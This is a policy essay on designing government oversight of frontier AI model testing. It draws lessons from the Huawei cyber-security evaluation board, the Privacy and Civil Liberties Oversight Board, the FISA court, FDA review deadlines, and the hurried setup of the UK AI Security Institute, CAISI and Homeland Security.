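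The reports led Huawei to fix particular faults but did much less to change how it wrote software. In 2018 the board objected that Huawei was using an operating system that its supplier would soon stop supporting. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the phone companies had updated or replaced 17 percent of the affected circuit boards. In 2020 they dealt with another 35 percent, and 23 percent reached the end of their supported life, which left 25 percent. But the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering.

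The reports also had limited influence on ministers. In January 2020, after two years of "limited assurance", the government still allowed Huawei a restricted role in new 5G networks. It reversed this in July, after American sanctions forced Huawei to redesign its products and made them harder to check. The Oversight Board had no say in the decision. Phone companies must remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, under the legal direction in the UK Government's *Huawei legal notices issued*.

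The yearly audits caught small threats to the centre's independence. The 2021 report recorded that in December 2020 Huawei had let lapse the letter that gave the centre's director control over money and staff. Huawei had also delivered six of nine requested pieces of hardware late. A separate contractual problem had limited GCHQ's freedom to choose which products the centre tested. None of this did obvious damage, but a company that wanted to weaken its examiners could use delays like these without refusing a request. The auditors did not assess the quality of the technical work, so the phone companies and Parliament had to rely on GCHQ's assurances about it.

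### Whether the candour would carry over

The board could be blunt partly because most of the faults, such as default passwords and outdated components, came from bad engineering. Its members could describe these faults without revealing intelligence, and GCHQ's experts did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. The board had to report every year, and the phone companies on it needed the results to protect their networks. Huawei also had a reason to cooperate, because it hoped passing inspection in Britain would reassure other governments.

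It helped that Huawei was foreign. Ministers welcomed its investment, including £1.2 billion announced in 2012, but did not have to defend it as a national champion. The NCSC, which had taken over GCHQ's part in this work, said in 2020 that it had not agreed such an arrangement with any other supplier.

UK AISI has the same advantage when it tests American models, but CAISI does not. Some features of the Huawei arrangement could still work for a country's own companies. A law could require an annual report. Hospitals and banks that depend on AI models could have seats on the board, as the phone companies did, because they would have a direct interest in hearing bad news.

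### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The nearest American equivalent is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews the government's own secret programmes. Congress created it on the recommendation of the 9/11 Commission and made it an independent agency in 2007. According to Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, its five members can read classified documents and question officials about counterterrorism programmes, and they can ask the attorney general to subpoena people outside the government. However, they can only recommend changes.

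The board's greatest success was its January 2014 report on the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. A majority concluded that the programme had no sound legal basis, and the board found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the collection the following year. But Edward Snowden had revealed the programme in June 2013, so both the programme and the board's report were public when Congress acted. The board had only just got a full-time chair when the leak happened, so nobody knows whether it would have found the programme by itself.

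The board has always been small. At the end of 2023 it had a budget of $12.3 million and 25 staff, only one of whom it identified as a technologist. The counterterrorism work it was supposed to oversee cost an estimated $175 billion in 2018, so it had about seven cents for every $1,000 of that spending. Just Security counted eight public reports and four follow-up assessments from the board. Only the chair worked full-time, most members left after about three years, and vacancies often left the board without a quorum. Critics, including one of its own members, complained that it had not tried to declassify its report on XKeyscore, an NSA system for searching intercepted internet traffic.

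On 21 January 2025 the White House emailed two Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten (the computer scientist who had examined NIST's dealings with the NSA), asking them to resign within two days. They refused and the White House dismissed them, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). The chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, left too. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) lists her among those dismissed, while The Record reports that she was already planning to leave. Only one member, a Republican, remained. Without a quorum the board could not open or close projects, but staff could continue work the board had already approved.

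In May 2025, federal judge Reggie Walton ruled that the dismissals were illegal. Six weeks later, an appeals court put his order on hold because the law creating the board does not explicitly limit the president's power to remove members, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Firing of Federal Privacy Board Democrats Reinstated*. The appeal then waited for a Supreme Court case about the Federal Trade Commission. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that a panel heard the appeal in November 2026. The members' lawyer argued that Congress had shown it wanted an independent board when it moved the board out of the president's office and deleted a clause that let the president remove members at will.

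Clearer legal protection might not have held either, as the dismissal at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests. In December 2025 the same appeals court held that Congress cannot constitutionally stop the president from removing National Labor Relations Board members without cause, according to Mondaq's *The NLRB In April 2026* (2026). A more robust safeguard would be to let the remaining members and senior staff open inquiries and publish reports without a quorum. A president could still dismiss people but would gain less by doing so.

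In spring 2026, the privacy board's staff still produced a useful report on Section 702, a law that lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. The FBI had cut its searches of this data for information about Americans from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026). But a staff report cannot show how board members from different parties disagree about the evidence. When the full board examined the same law in 2023, it split three to two and published both sides' arguments.

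### Inspectors general

An inspector general investigates waste and misconduct from inside an agency and can usually see all its records. There are exceptions in the intelligence agencies. For instance, the CIA's director can stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must explain why to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days.

Inspectors general can find mistakes that other checks miss. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, examined four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. Judges on the secret surveillance court had approved all four. Horowitz's team compared the applications with the FBI's files and found 17 significant errors and omissions. After he published his report, the court ordered the FBI to explain how it would prevent similar errors, and the FBI announced more than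 40 changes.

An inspector general for an AI oversight body could similarly compare a finding with the testers' logs to check whether anyone had softened it before it reached senior officials. The NSA and the Commerce Department already have inspectors general who could do this. But inspectors general are easy to remove. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them in a single evening, including the Defense Department's. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice, but she did not reinstate them.

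De Mooy would give inspectors a more definite task. If the officials reviewing AI models failed to publish a required report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress. They would also have to keep a public log of any waivers or extensions. If they kept missing reports, their authority would expire unless Congress renewed it, so they would face a consequence even if the inspector general was reluctant to challenge them.

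### The congressional intelligence committees

The law requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". Committee members can read most secret material and help set the agencies' budgets, so the committees have more formal power than any inspector general. But the White House can restrict the most sensitive briefings to a few leaders, who may struggle to use what they hear.

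Senator Jay Rockefeller, then the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, attended such a briefing in July 2003 about the NSA's warrantless surveillance of Americans. Afterwards he wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand, because he could not share the matter with a typist. He said he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and could not evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it, without being able to consult his staff. He kept a sealed copy of the letter. The programme continued, and the public did not learn of it until the *New York Times* revealed it in December 2005.

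The Senate committee had more effect when it had staff, time and permission to publish. Its investigators reviewed more than six million pages of records on the CIA's interrogation of terrorism suspects. In December 2014 the committee released a summary of about 500 pages, and the following year Congress restricted every agency to the interrogation methods in the army's manual. President Obama had already banned the harsher methods, but a later president could have revoked his order.

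A legislator briefed on a secret AI threshold is likely to be in Rockefeller's position. Judging whether a hacking test is sound takes specialist knowledge, so the committees would need their own cleared technical staff at the briefings. Otherwise officials could claim that Congress had reviewed the threshold even if no legislator at the briefing had understood it.

### The secret court and its outside advocates

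The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, decides whether the government may wiretap suspected spies and terrorists in the United States. It also approves the rules for Section 702. Its judges can read the secret evidence and reject requests, but they usually hear only from the government.

From 1979 to 2012 the court's judges approved almost 34,000 applications and rejected about a dozen. The few rejections understate the judges' influence, because the government withdraws or rewrites applications that they dislike. Judge Walton, who presided over the court before he heard the privacy board's case, told Congress that the court's questions had led to substantive changes in about 24 percent of applications over three months in 2013. But judges cannot question facts that nobody shows them, which is how the errors about Page got through.

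In 2015 Congress told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to appoint outside advocates with security clearances in cases that raise new or significant legal questions, unless it finds this inappropriate. The advocates can see the government's application and argue against it. There is good evidence that they have changed decisions. In 2018 they argued that the FBI's rules for searching Section 702 data were too loose, and the court agreed. A higher secret court largely upheld the ruling, and the FBI had to record its reason for searching for an American before reading the results. The public learned of this a year after the first ruling.

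The Volokh Conspiracy describes a newer example, in which the NSA helped vet people who wanted to enter the country. An advocate warned that this could expose the identities of Americans who appeared in the intelligence files, and the court limited what the NSA could pass on. The post expresses concern that the limits go too far, which is reasonable, but the case shows that one well-informed opponent can influence a secret court.

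A court for AI reviews could use outside advocates in the same way, but they should also be able to challenge approvals. A developer has every reason to object when the government wants to restrict its model. But if the government wants to approve a dangerous model, perhaps because its own agencies are keen to use it, neither the government nor the developer will appeal.

### A developer's right to reasons and an appeal

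A developer can check an oversight body well because it knows its own model and loses money from a mistaken restriction, but it first has to know what the body found. De Mooy proposes giving the developer written reasons that cover the evidence and the standard officials applied, with only narrow redactions for national security, and that explain how to get the restriction lifted. When the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's models, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of the flaw.

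She would also let the developer appeal to another government authority, but she doesn't specify which one. If the NSA's director restricted a model and the defence secretary heard the appeal, the defence department would be reviewing its own decision. A small panel of judges with security clearances and technical advisers would be more independent. It would have to rule within a couple of weeks, because a model may be outdated after six months.

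The developer's lawyers might still be unable to read the secret part of the evidence. In some national security cases, British courts appoint a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who sees the secret evidence and argues for the excluded person. After reading it, the advocate generally cannot discuss the case with that person without permission. This would be a serious handicap in an AI case, because the developer's engineers are the people most likely to spot a faulty test. Giving two or three of those engineers security clearance in advance would help more than appointing an advocate.

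### When the review runs out of time

Like OpenAI, De Mooy wants the developer to be free to release its model if the review is not finished by the deadline. To continue a restriction, the government would have to give its reasons and name the law that allows it. Without a time limit, the developer might never get a decision to appeal.

American merger law works in a similar way. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials do nothing, the merger can go ahead. Officials can extend the wait by demanding more information, but they generally have to go to court to block the merger.

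The objection is that a dangerous model is still dangerous if the testers run out of time. American drug regulation shows how serious this can be. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration objected within 60 days, a period the agency could extend. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The examiner, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was poor. As deadlines approached, she declared the application incomplete, which restarted the review period.

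In late 1961 doctors connected thalidomide with severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but relatively few in the United States, where it never went on general sale. New drugs were then approved automatically unless the Food and Drug Administration objected, so a less stubborn examiner could have let thalidomide through by doing nothing. In 1962 Congress abolished automatic approval and required the agency to approve each new drug explicitly.

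Kelsey could prevent the release only because the law let her reject an incomplete application. Similarly, the clock on an AI review should start when the developer has handed over everything the testers need, and stop if it delivers something late. Otherwise, a developer could use up the review with the kind of delays that Huawei's auditors recorded. The testers should also be able to extend the review once, for a fixed period, if they explain in writing which early result worries them. A staff shortage should not justify an extension, because allowing that would leave the government little incentive to hire enough testers.

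The default should also depend on how the developer plans to release the model. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can offer it to a limited group while testing continues, and switch it off if testers find something serious. But nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded its weights. For open-weight models with worrying early results, the better default is to wait for an explicit decision, with a quick appeal to keep the wait from becoming a ban.

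### Which checks need publicity

The surveillance court and its advocates changed the FBI's rules without the public knowing, because the court could give orders. An appeals panel with the power to overturn a restriction could work the same way, and a time limit takes effect whether or not anyone is monitoring it. Huawei's testers also got individual flaws fixed privately, because the phone companies and GCHQ could act on their findings.

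The privacy board and inspectors general can only make recommendations, so they mostly depend on publicity. An agency can ignore a secret recommendation with little consequence, as the White House ignored Rockefeller's letter. The intelligence committees have more power because they can cut an agency's budget in secret, but outsiders rarely learn how often they do.

Secret checks can correct decisions, but they earn little public trust until people learn that they have worked. The surveillance court gained some credibility when the government published rulings that criticised the FBI. An AI appeals panel could publish an annual report on how many restrictions it reviewed, how many it overturned, and whether anyone denied it evidence. The law should set the publication date, so outsiders notice if the report doesn't appear.

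## Building an oversight body in a hurry

Governments usually set up oversight bodies after a scare, when ministers want results within weeks. The order Trump signed in June 2026 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a classified test of AI models. The NSA could start immediately because it already had cleared staff, secure computers, money, and the legal authority to classify its own results and hire outside the ordinary civil service rules. A new civilian body has to acquire each of these.

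### How long the parts take

Federal agencies took about 101 days on average to hire someone in 2023, according to the Office of Personnel Management. A background investigation normally starts only after the candidate accepts an offer. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most of these investigations, was taking about eight months over Top Secret cases in late 2024, even leaving out the slowest tenth. From advertisement to clearance, a new tester therefore takes roughly:

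101 + 240 = 341 days

The framework was due on 1 August 2026. Even if a civilian body had advertised for testers on the day Trump signed the order, a typical recruit would have started work around 11 September 2026 and received a clearance around 9 May 2027. Officials can grant an interim clearance much sooner, but it does not give access to the most sensitive intelligence. Clearances are also generally limited to American citizens, which rules out many researchers at American AI companies.

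Intelligence work also requires a room that blocks eavesdropping and electronic signals, and officials have to approve the room before anyone uses it. There seems to be no reliable public average for how long this takes, but specialist builders tend to quote several months to two years. The body can build the room while it recruits, but only if it has the money at the start. American intelligence agencies had a combined budget of about $106 billion in 2024, more than 10,000 times what CAISI gets, so the NSA can assign people to an urgent job before a new body's first budget request reaches Congress.

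A short deadline therefore largely determines which agency does the work. This is a good reason to let the NSA run the first classified tests, but not a reason for its director to keep setting the threshold once civilian testers have their clearances. The June order gives no date for handing that power over.

### Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce

Britain started almost from nothing in April 2023, when the government announced an AI taskforce with £100 million in funding, Computer Weekly reported. The government modelled it on the Covid vaccine taskforce, and its chairman, Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. When Hogarth arrived in June, the technology secretary's department employed one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience.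 Eleven weeks later the team had more than 50 years of combined experience, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023).

| Date | Months since the announcement | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 0 | £100 million announced |
| June 2023 | 2 | Hogarth arrives and finds one researcher |
| October 2023 | 6 | Team has 150 years of combined experience |
| November 2023 | 7 | Taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute |
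| February 2024 | 10 | 23 technical researchers; testing of unreleased models has begun |
| May 2024 | 13 | More than 30 technical researchers; first published test results |

The October figure comes from Hogarth (2023), the February ones from Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, and the May ones from the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The headcounts are more informative than combined experience, which can overstate a team's capacity because five veterans with ten years each count as much as fifty people with one. Even with plenty of money and the prime minister's attention, Britain needed about ten months to begin testing unreleased models, and the first results it published were for publicly available models.

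The taskforce saved time by relying on existing organisations and experts. It worked with outside testers such as ARC Evals, which had already examined models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and it had more than 20 partner organisations by February 2024. The prime minister's data science team helped with computing. The director of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser sat on its advisory board with AI researchers and a family doctor, so the taskforce could draw on the security officials' knowledge without putting them in charge. It moved quickly while still following the usual Treasury spending controls and conflict-of-interest rules.

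By 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 models, according to its parent ministry's annual report (DSIT, 2026). That July, Andy Burnham abolished the ministry on becoming prime minister and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*). Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, long enough for about three generations of frontier models (Computer Weekly, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). Hogarth, still the institute's chairman, said that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. The Institute for Government estimates that each new department costs at least £15 million upfront, and far more in lost productivity (cited in Raconteur, *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*).

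The government replied that the move would put AI at the centre of its decisions. So far the institute has not visibly slowed down. It published tests of GPT-6 Astra in September and of GPT-6.2 Astra in December. Keeping senior staff probably helped. Jade Leung joined from OpenAI in October 2023, became chief technology officer the following spring, and was promoted to vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

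### CAISI's directors and budget

CAISI was already more than two years old when Mythos alarmed Washington in April 2026, but it had no settled leadership. That month the government chose Collin Burns as director and, within days, asked him to resign. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic, which was then suing the Pentagon. His successor, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, left in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) quotes a department official who said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, has been acting head since, and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

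Many of the people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a company that builds one. Britain hired Leung from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving, a research director, from Google DeepMind. If a government rules out candidates who have worked for these companies, it has few experts left to choose from. Former employees do have a conflict of interest if they own shares in the company or hope to return. The government can manage such conflicts by publishing rules before it recruits, for example that new staff must sell their shares and stay out of decisions about their former employer for a year. Nguyen and colleagues also want scholarships and stable careers, so that testers do not treat public service as a step toward a company job.

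CAISI's $10 million allocation is about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the allocation has not changed for three years. If each tester costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 testers and leave nothing for computing. A House bill would raise the amount to $20 million. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment to provide it because nobody could yet say exactly how much was necessary.

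The vacancy at the top made it easier for others to take over. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time Burns left. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. That may well have been a fair complaint, but a permanent director backed by statute would have been better able to improve coordination and keep the staff.

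Money alone would not have solved this. Mitch and colleagues studied older American security schemes and found that companies complied less where leadership and institutional capacity were weak. Britain gave its taskforce a chairman and a budget before it had a team. CAISI had staff but repeatedly lost its directors.

### The Department of Homeland Security

The United States built a much larger security body in a hurry after the attacks of September 2001. A handful of White House aides secretly drafted the plan for a Department of Homeland Security, and President Bush announced it in June 2002. He signed the law that November, and most of the department opened on 1 March 2003. It combined 22 agencies that together had about 170,000 employees.

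The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, put the Department of Homeland Security on its list of high-risk programmes in January 2003, before most of the agencies it was to absorb had moved. The GAO warned that such mergers take five to seven years. The department did not get a clean audit opinion on all its accounts until the 2013 financial year. The GAO narrowed its concerns in 2013 and again in 2023, but the department's computer and financial systems were still on the list in 2025, 22 years after it opened.

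The rush also hurt work that had little to do with terrorism. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which handles natural disasters, lost its independence and some of its responsibilities in the merger. This contributed to its poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, as did inexperienced leaders and the size of the storm. Congress then returned some of the agency's responsibilities and restricted the department's power to take them away again. An AI oversight body set up in a hurry to deal with hacking could neglect biological risks or privacy in the same way.

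An AI oversight body would be far smaller than the Department of Homeland Security and would not have to merge 22 agencies. The department's programme for protecting chemical plants from terrorists is a closer match. In October 2006 Congress gave the department six months to write the rules, and it published them on time. But five years later its inspectors had not approved a single plant's security plan. An internal memo leaked in 2011 described poorly trained staff and a lack of suitable procedures. In 2013 the GAO estimated that reviewing the roughly 3,100 plans would take another seven to nine years. The department then worked faster than that, but it was not able to enforce the rules until long after it had written them.

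### Whether to settle the design first

Nguyen and colleagues want the government to settle the main questions before it opens an AI oversight body, including who funds the body, whether companies can withdraw access and how it handles secrets. Otherwise, they argue, the government may have to rebuild the body after its first crisis of confidence, and the Homeland Security case supports them.

Winter and Bullock agree that early arrangements are hard to change, but they conclude that the government should build up expertise before adding rules. Nobody can predict what AI models will be able to do, so a government that writes detailed rules now will probably be stuck with bad ones. They point out that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so quick corrections are unlikely. To build expertise, they suggest measures such as a reserve corps of specialists from private companies whom the government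 could call on in an emergency.

The two proposals conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly address different problems. Nguyen and colleagues worry about who has power over whom, and letting a company choose its own examiner will still be unwise when AI improves. Winter and Bullock worry that rules describing the technology can go out of date in months.

Whether building capacity is harmless remains disputed. Officials with new staff and tools may look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock take this risk seriously and rely on elected politicians to restrain the officials. This safeguard is weaker when the work is secret, so even a body that only collects information needs rules about publication from the start.

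### Expiry clauses

A government in a hurry could instead create a provisional body that closes after a few years unless the legislature renews it. Supporters would have to defend the body to its critics when it came up for renewal, and doubtful legislators may be more willing to approve it if it is temporary.

The American record with expiry dates is mixed. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the 2001 attacks, with 16 surveillance provisions due to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The NSA used one of the other two to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When that provision expired in June 2015, members who wanted it back had to accept a law that ended the bulk collection. Both the expiry date and Snowden's leak helped bring about that change.

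The chemical plant programme shows the opposite danger, that a temporary programme can lapse when almost nobody in Congress has voted to end it. Congress authorised it for three years in 2006 and then kept extending it, often for a year or less at a time. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension, but one senator objected to a quick vote and the programme lapsed. Inspectors lost the power to enforce security rules at about 3,200 plants.

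An AI body with an expiry date would also struggle to recruit, because a researcher who waits eight months for a clearance will not want to lose the job a year later. A company that dislikes the tests could also stall until the body closes. An expiry date makes more sense for unusual powers than for the body itself. For example, the NSA's control of the threshold could end after two years and pass to civilian testers unless Congress voted to extend it, while the body would continue without a vote.

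### Provisional findings

An oversight body that opens in a hurry will also face pressure to declare models safe before it knows how to. Suppose it runs a hacking test ten times and the model fails every time. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the model's true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent. To show the rate is below 1 percent, the testers would need 299 failures in a row, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5 percent. Even then, the result would apply only to that version of the model, with those tools and that time limit.

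Testing AI agents is harder still. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that there is no standard way to test how safely agents act, even in simple tasks. If an agent books the right flight, a test that checks only the booking will record a success even if the agent made a serious mistake on the way. Testers would find that mistake only by examining every step.

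Because of these gaps, Nguyen and colleagues would certify processes, call early findings provisional, and have the body's charter require it to revise the test methods. An examiner can already check whether a company keeps complete logs of its agents' actions, restricts access to model weights, and tests each new version. A company can do all of this and still release a dangerous model, so the certificate should list the processes it covers without stating that the model is safe.

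A company can also use the word "provisional" as an excuse to dismiss any finding it dislikes. Testers can make this harder by publishing the range of plausible success rates and saying what further evidence would change their conclusion. Officials should be able to act on a provisional finding when the danger is serious, since the model may be off the market before testers are certain.

### What can wait

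| Feature | Can it wait? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Secure buildings and large computers | Yes, if the body can borrow them | Britain's taskforce used other people's testers and computing for its first months. |
| The exact threshold for covered models | Yes. An agency should be able to update it. | A California bill of 2024 covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million, as Winter and Bullock note. The governor had vetoed the bill. |
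| Certificates for models | Yes | Ten failed attempts at a test cannot rule out a success rate of one in four. |
| Limits on who can block publication | No | NIST's 1989 agreement with the NSA let a dispute freeze its work, and that provision lasted until 2010. |
| A clear line to the legislature | No | In 2004 the 9/11 Commission found that 88 congressional committees and subcommittees oversaw Homeland Security and urged Congress to simplify this. A decade later there were more than 100. |
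| A legal duty to examine privacy and civil rights | No | The 2002 law gave Homeland Security a civil rights office. When the department dismissed most of its staff in 2025, campaigners could sue because the law still required the office. UK AISI had no such law to protect its work on discrimination. |
| Conflict-of-interest rules for staff | No | CAISI lost a director within days over a former job that a published rule could have dealt with in advance. |

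The legislature can give the body its powers over companies in stages. It could begin with voluntary tests and compulsory reports, then add the right to demand access to a model, and only later, if at all, the power to restrict one. In the EU, companies' duties began in August 2025 and enforcement began a year later. But the Commission's evaluation unit still had only 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect, so delaying enforcement does not by itself ensure that the body will have enough testers.

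The law could instead begin each power only when the body has the capacity to use it. The right to demand models, for example, might begin once the body had 50 qualified testers. But a government that disliked oversight could then delay the power indefinitely by not hiring enough testers. The law would therefore also need a deadline after which the power begins regardless of staffing and the body can bring in outside testers, as Britain's taskforce did in 2023.
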